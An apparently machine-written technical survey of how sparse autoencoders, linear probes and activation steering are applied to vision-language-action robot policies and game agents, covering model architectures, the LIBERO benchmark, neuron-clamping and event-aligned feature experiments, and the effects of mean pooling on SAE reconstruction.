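# Sparse autoencoders, probes and activation steering on robot and game-playing policies

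## Robot policies, game agents and the three tools

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds in its layers, in what form, and how that information shapes the output. Researchers developed most of its current methods on large language models, which generate text, but they have also applied three of them to networks that control robot arms or play games. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal state into a long list of separate features. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can read some quantity off that state. Activation steering edits the state while the network runs, to see whether behavior changes. The work on games goes back at least to 2021, when *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by McGrath and colleagues, probed a chess-playing network. Most of the robot work dates from 2025 and 2026. It is still unclear how much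 the tools' usefulness depends on the network producing text.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A policy is a network that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Most of the robot policies that interpretability researchers have studied are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model pretrained on internet images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. This further training is usually imitation. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) write the objective as maximizing the probability of the demonstrated action, given the camera images and the written instruction.

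The simplest case is OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), two vision encoders turn each patch of a 224 by 224 pixel camera image into a vector. A small network called the projector maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The image patches and the words of the instruction then form one sequence, which the language model, Llama 2, processes. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, splits each layer's contribution into an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone. The vector a layer produces at a given position is called an activation, and all three tools work on activations.

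What happens at the far end differs between models, and the differences matter for everything a researcher can do with them.

**Discrete action tokens.** A command in OpenVLA consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. A language model can only choose among the entries of its vocabulary, so OpenVLA divides the range of each number (from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data) into 256 equal bins and replaces the 256 least-used entries of Llama's vocabulary with them. Each of these action tokens stands for one bin. To move the arm for one timestep, the model predicts seven action tokens in a row, as it would predict text.

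Binning works badly at high control rates. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed why with a toy task in which a small transformer had to predict a smooth curve through four given points. The same curves were sampled at 25 to 800 steps, and the error climbed with the sampling rate until the model just repeated the first value. When a smooth movement has many samples, each token is nearly the same as the one before, so next-token prediction teaches the model very little. FAST therefore compresses a whole action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, before training. It applies a discrete cosine transform (also used in JPEG images) to each dimension of the commands, scales and rounds the coefficients so that most become zero, and merges frequent combinations into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, which is also used to build the vocabularies of language models. The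 resulting policy, π0-FAST, matched a diffusion-based version of the same model after as little as a fifth of the training time. The compression makes tokens harder to interpret, because a token in π0-FAST may describe a slow sweep of several dimensions across the entire chunk, while a token in OpenVLA describes one number at one moment.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) keeps OpenVLA's main network but replaces its output stage with continuous regression. The resulting model, OpenVLA-OFT, receives empty placeholders at the action positions, which can all attend to one another. A small network converts the final vectors into continuous action values, and training minimizes their average absolute difference from the demonstrated commands. The model produces all 56 numbers for an eight-timestep chunk in one pass, where the original would need 56. Average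 success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5 to 97.1 percent, and the model generated actions 26 times as fast.

**Flow matching and diffusion.** Other models generate a chunk by refining random noise over several steps; π0.5 uses ten. An action expert does the refining. It is a separate and usually smaller set of weights that attends to the vision-language model's internal state. Black and colleagues pretrained π0.5 on discrete FAST tokens, then added the expert in a second training stage. The model also writes out a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", before it moves. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a model small enough for consumer hardware. It keeps only the first half of its vision-language model's layers, and its expert alternates between attending to that model and attending to the other actions in the chunk. In NVIDIA's humanoid-robot model,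 *GR00T N1* (2025), the action expert is a diffusion transformer, as it is in the next version, *GR00T N1.5 3B*. NVIDIA replaced N1.5 with *GR00T N1.6* in December 2025, but N1.5 is the version that interpretability researchers have examined most closely.

| Model | Output | Computation per movement | Networks to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Action tokens, 256 bins per number | Seven passes for one timestep | One transformer |
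| π0-FAST | Compressed action tokens | One pass per token, for a whole chunk | One transformer |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous numbers by regression | One pass for a chunk (eight timesteps on LIBERO) | One transformer |
| π0.5 | Continuous chunk by flow matching | One pass of the vision-language model, then ten of the expert | Vision-language model and action expert |
| SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 | Continuous chunk by flow matching | One pass of the vision-language model, then several of the expert | Vision-language model and action expert |

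Game-playing agents have little in common with these models. A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts from random weights and learns from reward by playing, without demonstrations or text, so it learns no language. It takes a screen image or board position as input and picks from a short, fixed list of moves or buttons. Many agents also output an estimate of how well the game will go from the current position. The networks are often small and convolutional, so they may have no tokens. They are easier to study in some ways, since a game can run for millions of steps with little compute and its rules provide exact labels for what is on the board.

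### Testing in closed loop

A policy runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the policy observes next, so a small error early on can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covered. Researchers therefore evaluate a policy on rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, whereas they can judge a language model one answer at a time. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts that end with the task done. Shukor and colleagues point out that when a policy predicts chunks of actions, the robot typically executes an entire chunk before the policy sees a new image.

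LIBERO is the standard testbed in simulation. Kim and colleagues describe four suites, each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations for a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm. The suites vary the scene layout, the objects, the goal, or the task length. Developers fine-tune a policy on a suite's demonstrations, then run it on the same ten tasks, and the simulator checks whether each attempt succeeded. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used 250 rollouts per suite for their baselines in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. At a success rate near 90 percent, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a drop of one or two points after an intervention could easily be chance.

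High scores on LIBERO also overstate what a policy can do. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, had zero success on every LIBERO task when the objects were moved slightly, while π0.5 reached at most 38 percent success. A policy can pass the standard test by repeating the movements in its demonstrations, and any claim that a network "represents the bowl" based on LIBERO alone must account for this.

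DROID is a large and varied collection of real robot demonstrations recorded in many places, and researchers also use the matching robot setup for tests on hardware. The OpenVLA team included DROID in their training mix but removed it for the last third of training because accuracy on its action tokens stayed low. They suspected that the model was too small or DROID's share of the mix too low. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the problem to binning, because DROID has a higher control frequency than the datasets on which OpenVLA did well. Their own DROID policy, trained with compressed tokens, followed written instructions in new environments. That result favors their explanation, though their policy differed from OpenVLA in more than its tokens. For interpretability, DROID offers the variety that LIBERO lacks, but testing a policy on the DROID setup requires a physical arm and a person to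 reset the scene after every attempt.

### Concepts as directions

All three tools lean on the linear representation hypothesis: a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If h is an activation with d numbers, the hypothesis says that, approximately,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length one (say, for "the gripper is closed") and aᵢ is the strength of that concept in the current input. To read a concept one projects h onto its direction, and to write one, one adds a multiple of the direction to h.

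A network may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions (m > d). It could do this through superposition, which means storing concepts along directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Projecting h onto dᵢ then returns aᵢ plus a small interference term, aⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), from every other active concept j. The total interference stays small as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Superposition also explains why researchers learn so little from looking at single neurons, since each neuron takes part in many directions. Both claims are empirical, and a network could violate either. For example, it could store an angle as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

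### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions without anyone naming them first. It is a small separate network, and its training leaves the policy's weights alone. The TopK version, now common, works in three steps. It first subtracts a learned offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by an encoder matrix E, which gives one score for each of m features. It then keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

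z = TopK(E(h − b))

Finally it rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of a decoder matrix D:

ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts E, D and b to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over many activations. Each column of D is a feature's direction, and the matching entry of z is its strength. With k = 64, the SAE must reconstruct each activation using at most 64 features. Researchers hope that the features that give the lowest error will match the concepts the network uses, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

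Older SAEs have no fixed k and instead penalize the sum of the feature strengths. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the kB largest scores across a batch of B activations, so a complicated moment can use more features than a simple one. Researchers usually report an SAE's quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A value of 1 means a perfect copy. This fraction doesn't measure how well a policy still acts when the copy replaces the original activations.

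Robot SAEs have much smaller dictionaries, relative to the activations they decompose, than language-model SAEs. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times as many features as dimensions as the typical range for language models. Under superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a dictionary needs more entries than dimensions to list them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) used exactly as many features as the activation has dimensions (2,048 in the vision-language part of π0.5), because larger dictionaries filled up with dead features, which never fire. Jin and colleagues tried eight times as many features as dimensions on OpenVLA (32,768 for 4,096), but at the three deeper layers they examined, only 3 to 8 percent were alive. That is about 1,000 to 2,600 features, fewer than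 the layer has dimensions. A policy running ten kitchen-table tasks may use only a modest number of concepts, or the training data may have been too narrow to bring out the rest. These explanations would call for different remedies, and the counts alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### Linear probes

A probe starts from the opposite end, with a quantity that the researcher already has in mind. Given activations h and a label y for each, such as the height of the gripper, one fits

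ŷ = w·h + c

by least squares, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). For yes-or-no labels, a logistic function turns the same sum into a probability. If the probe predicts well on data that it did not see in fitting, the layer holds the quantity in a form that a linear formula can read. With robots the held-out data should come from separate episodes, because neighboring frames of one episode are nearly identical and a probe can score well by remembering them.

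A probe may predict the gripper's height accurately simply because the policy received that information as input. π0.5 takes the robot's joint positions as text tokens, and SmolVLA takes them as a separate token. The probe should therefore be compared with a baseline, the same linear fit trained on the raw input (the robot state or the pixels). Only the margin over that baseline is evidence about what the network computed. A second check fits the same probe to the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture, which shows how much accuracy random mixing of the input can produce.

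Even a wide margin doesn't show whether the policy uses the information. To test this, Grant and colleagues remove the probe's direction w from the activation h, replacing h with h − (h·w)w/‖w‖², and check whether the policy's actions change.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction to an activation during a run and leaves the weights as they are:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α is a number that sets how strongly to steer along it; a negative α steers the opposite way. One way to get v is to average the activations over inputs that show a concept and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. Alternatively, v can be the weight vector of a probe or a decoder column of an SAE. Swann and colleagues add an SAE decoder column to the residual stream of π0.5.

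Jin and colleagues use a related edit that multiplies a feature's current activation. They encode h into z, multiply the chosen entries by α to get z′, and return h + (Dz′ − Dz) to the network. Setting α = 1 changes nothing, setting α = 0 switches the chosen features off, and inactive features stay inactive whatever the value of α. Because the edit adds only the difference between the two reconstructions, it preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. Either edit affects the next words when applied to a language model, but in a policy it usually stays on for many timesteps, and the changed actions affect later camera images.

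### What the tools rely on, and how well they work on text

Jin and colleagues name two properties of language models that make these tools practical. First, the outputs are words, so a researcher can multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that produces the model's word scores (the logit lens) to see which words the feature promotes, or read the passages on which it fires most strongly. Second, text examples are easy to get, so another model can write an explanation for each feature and test it on fresh passages, repeating this thousands of times. Researchers can also train an SAE on billions of activations, because any text will do as input. By contrast, Jin and colleagues ran 50 rollouts of each LIBERO task for their robot SAEs, 2,000 in all, and many frames within a rollout look alike.

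Even with these advantages, the record on language models is mixed. Probes have held up best. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a single SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its model Claude brought the bridge into conversations about anything. But *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that plain prompting beat all of them, and that SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs in conditions that ought to favor them, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent gain over ordinary baselines. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that SAE-based probes did worse than plain linear ones at spotting harmful requests, and moved effort away from SAEs. An April 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues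 still lists as open problems dead features, high cost, reconstruction errors that build up through the layers, and absorption, in which broad features crowd out specific ones. The remaining case for SAEs is exploration, when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, and Jin and colleagues chose them partly because they need no labels. Steering may compare better with prompting on robots than on text, since four of the five VLAs that Grant and colleagues tested gave the instruction less weight than the camera image whenever the scene alone revealed the goal.

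## Naming a feature when the output is a movement

After an SAE or a probe finds a direction, researchers still have to work out what it represents. In a language model, the logit lens gives them a list of words. A robot policy outputs movements, so interpreting a direction is less straightforward. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, also interpreted directions through words, on the theory that a policy built on a language model still uses that model's concepts internally. Jin and colleagues instead matched features to recurring moments in the robot's behavior, such as a grasp or a release.

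### Neurons with word lists

The word method comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They studied the feed-forward part of each layer in two language models, one of them GPT-2. This part computes one coefficient per neuron from the activation x at a position, then adds up fixed vectors weighted by those coefficients:

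FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

Geva and colleagues call each wᵢ a value vector. The coefficients change with every input, but the value vectors are fixed weights. The sum goes into the residual stream, which the model eventually multiplies by its vocabulary matrix E to score words. So E·wᵢ shows which words' scores neuron i raises when its coefficient is positive, and researchers can compute it without running the model.

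Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look at the top 30 words for each value vector in a sample and mark any pattern shared by at least four of the words. The students tied 55 percent of the words to a concept in one model and 37 percent in GPT-2. Because people see patterns in noise, the study used random vectors with the same mean and spread as a control, and the figures for these were 23 and 16 percent. Raising the weight of ten value vectors in GPT-2 also cut the toxicity of its text by almost half, which suggests that the word lists describe something the model uses.

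Häon and colleagues preferred this method to SAEs because it needs no training data. Robot datasets are small, and an SAE trained on them would probably miss concepts that the policy kept from its earlier training on text and images. However, the method names each neuron separately, so it can miss a concept that is spread over many.

They then checked whether the word lists still showed patterns after robot training. They drew ten value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and ten from each layer of the robot policy built on it. Using the same four-in-thirty rule, they found patterns at similar rates in both. One neuron in layer 15 of the robot model promotes "tough", "strength" and "toughness", and one in the last layer promotes Spanish given names. Action tokens appear in the top-100 lists of every layer, usually at a few percent or more,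 and are most common in the last. They estimated that robot training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions. When they compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, nearly all of the largest shifts were among action tokens. Words common in DROID's instructions appeared only 1.2 times as often as before.

A surviving word list shows that a neuron kept its old meaning, but the policy may not use that meaning. Fine-tuning tends not to change a weight that doesn't affect the robot's error, so a neuron may still promote Spanish names only because fine-tuning didn't change it. To find out whether the policy used the neurons, Häon and colleagues had to change them and watch the arm.

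### Clamping the "slow" and "fast" neurons

Their edit is simple. They choose a set S of neurons whose word lists share a theme and overwrite the coefficient of each with the same number α. The layer's output then shifts by

Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

and the shift carries through all later layers. The clamp holds whether or not the neurons would have been active, so it forces a concept on the policy at every timestep. (The multiplicative edit that Jin and colleagues use leaves an inactive feature inactive.)

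The simulation experiments ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten long tasks. The researchers picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons by hand, clamped them at strengths from 2 to 20, and ran ten rollouts of each task per configuration. The arm moved 27.73 percent further on average with the fast clusters than with the slow ones, and 148.54 percent further in one configuration. All ten matched comparisons were significant at p < 0.001. But the effect sizes (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so in at least one configuration the effect was close to zero and in the wrong direction. With 100 rollouts per configuration, a difference that small could reach p < 0.001 only if paired rollouts were very similar. The test may have counted individual timesteps, which are not independent. Comparing fast clusters with slow ones also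 does not distinguish whether the fast clusters sped the arm up or the slow ones slowed it down.

In a second experiment, Häon and colleagues grouped neurons automatically by the similarity of their top words, then clamped the group closest to the word "up" in different layers. The average displacement was 0.007 when they clamped it in the first half of the layers, 0.086 in the second half and 0.098 in all layers. They take this as a sign that explicit concepts of motion sit mostly in the final layers. However, their measure may not capture upward movement, because they report displacement along the y-axis, whereas Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, treat z as the vertical axis in the same simulator.

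The late-layer result also has a less interesting possible explanation. A neuron near the output has few layers after it to turn the concept "up" into a movement, so much of its effect may come from directly changing the scores of action tokens. Some of the word lists do contain action tokens. One of the "slow" neurons from the later hardware tests has four of them among its top ten entries, next to "slow" and "slowly". Clamping it might slow the arm because of those four tokens, in which case the label "slow" would fit only by coincidence.

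The hardware tests used π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The model couldn't do tasks on it without further training, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on their own demonstrations. In 75 episodes the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it low, at medium height or high. In another 120 it put a toy seal on a plate at slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each concept they searched the top-ten lists for keywords ("slow" and "safe" for slow, "fast" and "risk" for fast), took the six best-matching neurons and clamped them at 10. They compared this with the unsteered policy, with six random neurons clamped at 10, and with a changed prompt such as "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had ten rollouts.

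The "low" cluster gave the lowest trajectories and the "slow" cluster the smallest movements. The random neurons made little difference, and the changed prompts had a weaker effect than the clamps. But the "high" and "fast" clusters gave about the same results as no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already treat its default as high and fast. That is possible, but a third of the demonstrations were at medium height or speed, and the results would look the same if the "high" and "fast" neurons had no influence on the arm.

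In the speed test, the researchers computed the actions for all conditions at each timestep but executed only the unsteered one, so the policy received the same images in every condition. This allows a clean comparison of commands, but it doesn't test whether a policy steered to be slow stays slow, or still finishes the task, once its own movements determine the images it receives next.

The fine-tuning data matter for both tests. The demonstrations included low and slow movements, so the clamp had to bring out a variation that the policy had just learned, which is easier than producing a new one. The setup also puts the prompt baseline at a disadvantage. All 75 penguin episodes had the same instruction, so fine-tuning did not train the policy to respond to differences in wording, and a prompt with "low" added to the front was unlike any in the fine-tuning data. The UR5 results support the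 narrower claim that neurons picked only by their words can shift a movement in the direction the words describe, at least for two of the four concepts.

### When the movement comes from an action expert

Everything so far depends on policies that choose actions from a vocabulary. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the framework applies only to such models. This is hard to dispute for the action expert itself, which produces continuous commands and doesn't score words. In π0.5, the expert's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the vision-language model's has 2,048, so the expert's vectors are the wrong size for the vocabulary matrix.

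The vision-language part of such a model still has a vocabulary, however, and a researcher can clamp neurons there. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tried this on DualVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings, in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*. Its vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, learned to write arrow symbols instead of direction words, and a separate diffusion policy generates the movement. The value vectors for "forward", "left" and "right" were still present after this training. Raising the "forward" neurons and lowering the "turn" neurons increased forward moves by 3.2 percent and cut left turns by 19.3 percent and right turns by 0.8 percent. Raising the "left" neurons and lowering the "right" neurons increased left turns by 7.8 percent and cut right turns by 3.0 percent. All of these changes were in the expected direction. But the test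 covered five episodes and had no random-neuron control, and the first intervention reduced left turns over twenty times as much as right turns, so it is hard to call it a precise way to control turning.

Jin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on π0.5, and the steering failed. Their robot, a Mobile ALOHA arm, had learned to approach either a cluster of red chips or a cluster of yellow ones. They kept the instruction at "Approach the chips", picked six neurons in the vision-language part for each color by their words (red, crimson, scarlet and so on), and clamped them at 10, as Häon and colleagues had done. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for six random neurons. Naming the color in the prompt worked better. The two studies differ in task as well as architecture, since a color has to select an object in the scene, while "slow" only has to modify a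 movement already under way. Still, in this test a color word attached to a neuron was a poor guide to where the arm would go.

Khayatan and colleagues get around the missing vocabulary by using measurements as names. For every activation in the action expert, they compute the speed of the resulting action, then compare the activations behind the fastest actions with those behind the slowest. "Fast" then has an exact meaning, in distance per timestep. Like a probe, though, this method only works for a quantity the researcher has thought of beforehand, and in their experiments it had to be one that can be calculated from the commands.

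### Events as names

Jin and colleagues used the robot's trajectory to name features that nobody had specified in advance. Their pipeline first picks out key moments, or keyframes, with an algorithm from *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built it to shorten the sequences that a robot has to imitate. Two endpoints are enough to describe a straight movement of the robot's hand, so the algorithm looks for the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed error of the real path. A sharp change of direction usually needs a point, while a long smooth reach needs few. On LIBERO this gave between four and seven keyframes per rollout.

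The next step groups keyframes that show the same event. Position alone is not enough, because a robot may grasp an object and release it a few centimeters away. Jin and colleagues therefore describe each keyframe by the average image embedding of five frames around it, the hand's position and gripper state, and the fraction of the rollout that has passed. They give the images the most weight and cluster the keyframes separately for each task. A cluster counts as an event only if it appears in at least half of the task's rollouts. On LIBERO's long tasks, 61 of OpenVLA's 74 clusters met this threshold. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote a short phrase for each of OpenVLA's clusters and assigned it to a phase such as contact or release. The scoring does not use these labels.

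Now each SAE feature gets a score for how well its activity lines up with the events. Jin and colleagues take a window of five timesteps on either side of a keyframe and compare the feature's activation with three shapes:

- a pulse, which peaks at the keyframe and falls off on both sides;
- a step up, which is low before the keyframe and high from then on;
- a step down, which is the reverse.

They subtract each template's mean and scale it to length one, giving q̃. The score of a window is

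s = max(0, Σ q̃(δ) z(t + δ)), summed over δ from −5 to 5

where z is the feature's activation and t the time of the keyframe. Because q̃ sums to zero, a feature that stays constant through the window scores nothing, however strong it is. A feature that switches on when the gripper closes scores highly on the step up. They average the scores within each rollout, keep the best template, and average again over rollouts and over events. The score still grows with the size of the change, so among features with the same time course, those with larger activations come out ahead.

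Jin and colleagues compared this event-aligned ranking with two simpler ones, one by average activation inside the same windows and one by average activation over the whole task. The top features in the two simpler rankings overlapped by 97 percent on π0.5 and 95 percent on OpenVLA. The event-aligned ranking shared only 5 percent of its top features with either of them on OpenVLA, and about half on π0.5. A fourth list contained random features that were active at least once.

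### Switching event features off

A high score means only that a feature changes when an event happens. To test whether the policy depends on the feature, Jin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time, each for an entire rollout. They used the edit that adds only the resulting change in the SAE's output to the original activation. This choice of edit matters most for OpenVLA, which mostly fails when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. They tested the top five features of each ranking on OpenVLA and the top three on π0.5, with five rollouts per task. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points, for some layers.

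| Part of the policy | Success without edit | Event-aligned | Window average | Task average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −0.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | −95.6 | −96.2 | −96.2 | −23.4 |
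| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | −81.2 | −96.4 | −96.4 | −7.1 |

Event scoring is clearly useful on OpenVLA. Its 19-point drop is far outside the noise, but the drops of about four points for the rival rankings are not, since the baseline alone, from 400 rollouts, has a standard error of over two points. Three of the five features caused nearly all of the 19-point drop. In one failed rollout, the robot could no longer find, grasp or place a package of cream cheese that it had previously handled without trouble.

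Hardly any single feature matters in the vision-language part of π0.5. Jin and colleagues also zeroed 16 random features together, which cut success on the LIBERO-Goal suite from 97.8 to 8.0 percent at layer 0 but had almost no effect at layer 16. They explain that the action expert reads the vision-language model layer by layer, so an edit at a late layer can affect only the few layers that follow.

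In the action expert, by contrast, zeroing any high-ranked feature breaks the policy, whichever ranking picked it, so the test can't distinguish a feature tied to the grasp from one that is always on. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity rather than as evidence about events. Scaling the features down gradually instead of zeroing them didn't help, because success fell from normal to zero over a narrow range of strengths.

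To test how much this depends on having an SAE, Jin and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which they scaled the best event-aligned feature to 0.6 of its strength and moved the activation equally far along other directions. On the action expert's layer 17, success fell from 99.0 to 77.0 percent with the SAE feature, to 79.5 with a principal component and to 89.0 with a direction from a random orthogonal set. The difference between the SAE feature and the principal component is within the error. On OpenVLA, none of the edits at this strength had a measurable effect.

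### What an event name can tell you

A feature can be described by an event, as in "active when the arm releases the object". Several of Jin and colleagues' results suggest that such descriptions should be read loosely. In OpenVLA, the same few features score highly for many different events, so the top feature for a release may also be the top feature for an approach. In the action expert, the high scores are spread over many features and don't differ much between events until layer 17.

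They also tested whether a feature is specific to the task it came from. They took the best feature for each of 30 events on LIBERO's long tasks and suppressed it twice, once on the task the event came from and once on a different task. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. For the action expert, with a milder edit, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Many of these features probably serve steps that most tasks share, such as reaching or grasping. Event names would fit such features reasonably well, but a feature that supports movement in general would give the same result.

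A short edit does less damage than a permanent one. On twelve tasks that the unedited π0.5 had completed, zeroing one layer-17 feature of the action expert throughout the rollout reduced success to 16.7 percent. Zeroing it only in the last 30 steps before completion reduced success to 71.1 percent, and zeroing it only in an earlier 30-step interval where it was most active reduced success to 58.3 percent. Much of the collapse in the table may therefore come from holding the edit in place while errors build up.

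The names also depend on the particular SAE. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, and at most two of the top five features matched between any pair. Zeroing top features of the action expert still caused average drops of 67.0 to 88.7 points with all three, which suggests that the SAEs divide up the same important activity in different ways.

Ideally, amplifying a feature would produce more of the movement it is named for. Jin and colleagues measured how high π0.5 lifts a bowl before placing it, while scaling features in layer 5 of the action expert. At 1.5 times normal strength, two features raised the lift by 6.1 and 7.2 cm with no failures, but one of them came from the random list rather than a ranking. In a follow-up with different SAEs and new starting positions, an event-ranked feature raised the lift by only 0.9 cm compared with no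 edit, and a second such feature did no better on a milk carton than a random one. Amplifying the bowl feature under an unrelated instruction did not produce a lift. The event scores help find features that the policy relies on, but they poorly predict which feature will change a movement in a chosen way.

On the real Mobile ALOHA arm, Jin and colleagues kept the edits mild, because strong ones had made the simulated arm unstable and could have made the real one injure someone nearby. The more strongly they suppressed selected features in layer 17, the further the hand was from the chips named in the prompt. Edits to earlier layers gave noisier results. The edits weakened the robot's response to the instruction but did not reliably control which color of chips it approached.

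### Events that the arm's motion doesn't show

Keyframes come only from the path of the robot's hand, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this misses events that don't change the path. If an object slips from the gripper while the arm carries it in a straight line, and the arm keeps going, the path has no bend. The algorithm then places no keyframe there, so no feature can be scored for responding to the slip. The same happens when the robot picks up the wrong object with the same movement. The second step uses images and gripper state, but it misses these events too because it looks only around keyframes.

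If the policy detects the loss and turns back, the path does bend, but the keyframe then marks the recovery rather than the slip. The clustering step would probably discard that keyframe anyway, because it drops any event that occurs in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, and slips should be rarer than that in a policy that usually succeeds. This filter limits the analysis to the regular steps of a task, so it is most likely to remove the failures a safety engineer would most want to trace.

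The word method doesn't have this blind spot because it needs no rollouts. One could search the value vectors for neurons that promote "slip" or "drop". But the word lists come from the weights, so they can't show whether such a neuron activates when an object falls, and "drop" could also mean a deliberate release. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

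Jin and colleagues propose adding signals for object motion, contact and force. This should be fairly easy in a simulator, where the position of every object is known, but a physical robot would need object tracking or force sensors. The filter that requires an event to occur in half of all rollouts would also have to change before a rare slip could count as an event.

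## Tokens, pooling and reconstruction error in a running robot

Before researchers can match a feature to a word or an event, they have to decide which vectors the SAE takes as input and how to judge its quality. In language models, they usually give it the activation at a single token position and test how closely it reconstructs that activation. Both practices cause problems in robot policies, because token positions there represent very different things, and an SAE can capture 99.9 percent of the variance in a policy's activations and still leave the arm unable to finish a single task.

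### What a token position holds

Every position in a language model holds a piece of text, but a position in a VLA may hold an image patch, a word of the instruction, the robot's joint positions or an action slot, which the model uses to produce movement. Each action slot in OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT represents one number in a command. Each slot in π0.5 represents the whole command for one of the next 50 timesteps, and it has ten successive activations at every layer, one for each refinement step.

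Jin and colleagues therefore index each activation in the expert by query time, refinement step and slot, and match slot j to the moment j timesteps after the query. On their real arm, which takes 30 commands a second, the last slot corresponds to a movement more than 1.5 seconds after the query.

The input to π0.5 includes positions with no content, such as padding after the instruction and a block for a camera that the LIBERO robot does not have. When Jin and colleagues measured their SAEs on all positions in the vision-language part, the SAEs explained at least 96.3 percent of the variance at every layer. When they counted only positions with real content, the lowest figure for the same SAEs was 85.2 percent. The empty positions had partly inflated this usual quality score, but excluding them did not change the conclusions about single-feature edits.

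### Averaging over the action slots

Mean pooling replaces the activations of all the slots with their average before the SAE processes them. It is tempting because 50 vectors per query become one, and each moment then has a single list of active features. To see the cost, write the activation at slot s as

hₛ = h̄ + (hₛ − h̄)

where h̄ is the average over slots. The pooled SAE receives only h̄, so it loses everything that makes one slot different from another. A chunk of 50 timesteps can include reaching for a bowl, closing the gripper and lifting. The average has to describe an open gripper and a closed one at once.

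Grant and colleagues tested whether this matters by running policies on an SAE's output. They trained per-token and mean-pooled SAEs on activations from successful rollouts, with 64 active features and a dictionary eight times the size of the activation. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, copying the pooled reconstruction to every slot, and measured success on LIBERO. They repeated this for each layer of the part of the model that produces actions. In addition to the models already described, they tested X-VLA, which has about a billion parameters and generates actions by flow matching in a 24-layer transformer. The table averages over layers. The error column gives the per-token SAE's squared error as a fraction of the variance, and the last column is for a variant trained with an extra term that rewards similarity over time.

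| Model | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE | Per-token error | Per-token SAE with temporal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 0.018 | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 0.072 | 46.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.008 | 23.5% |
| SmolVLA (expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.002 | 35.1% |
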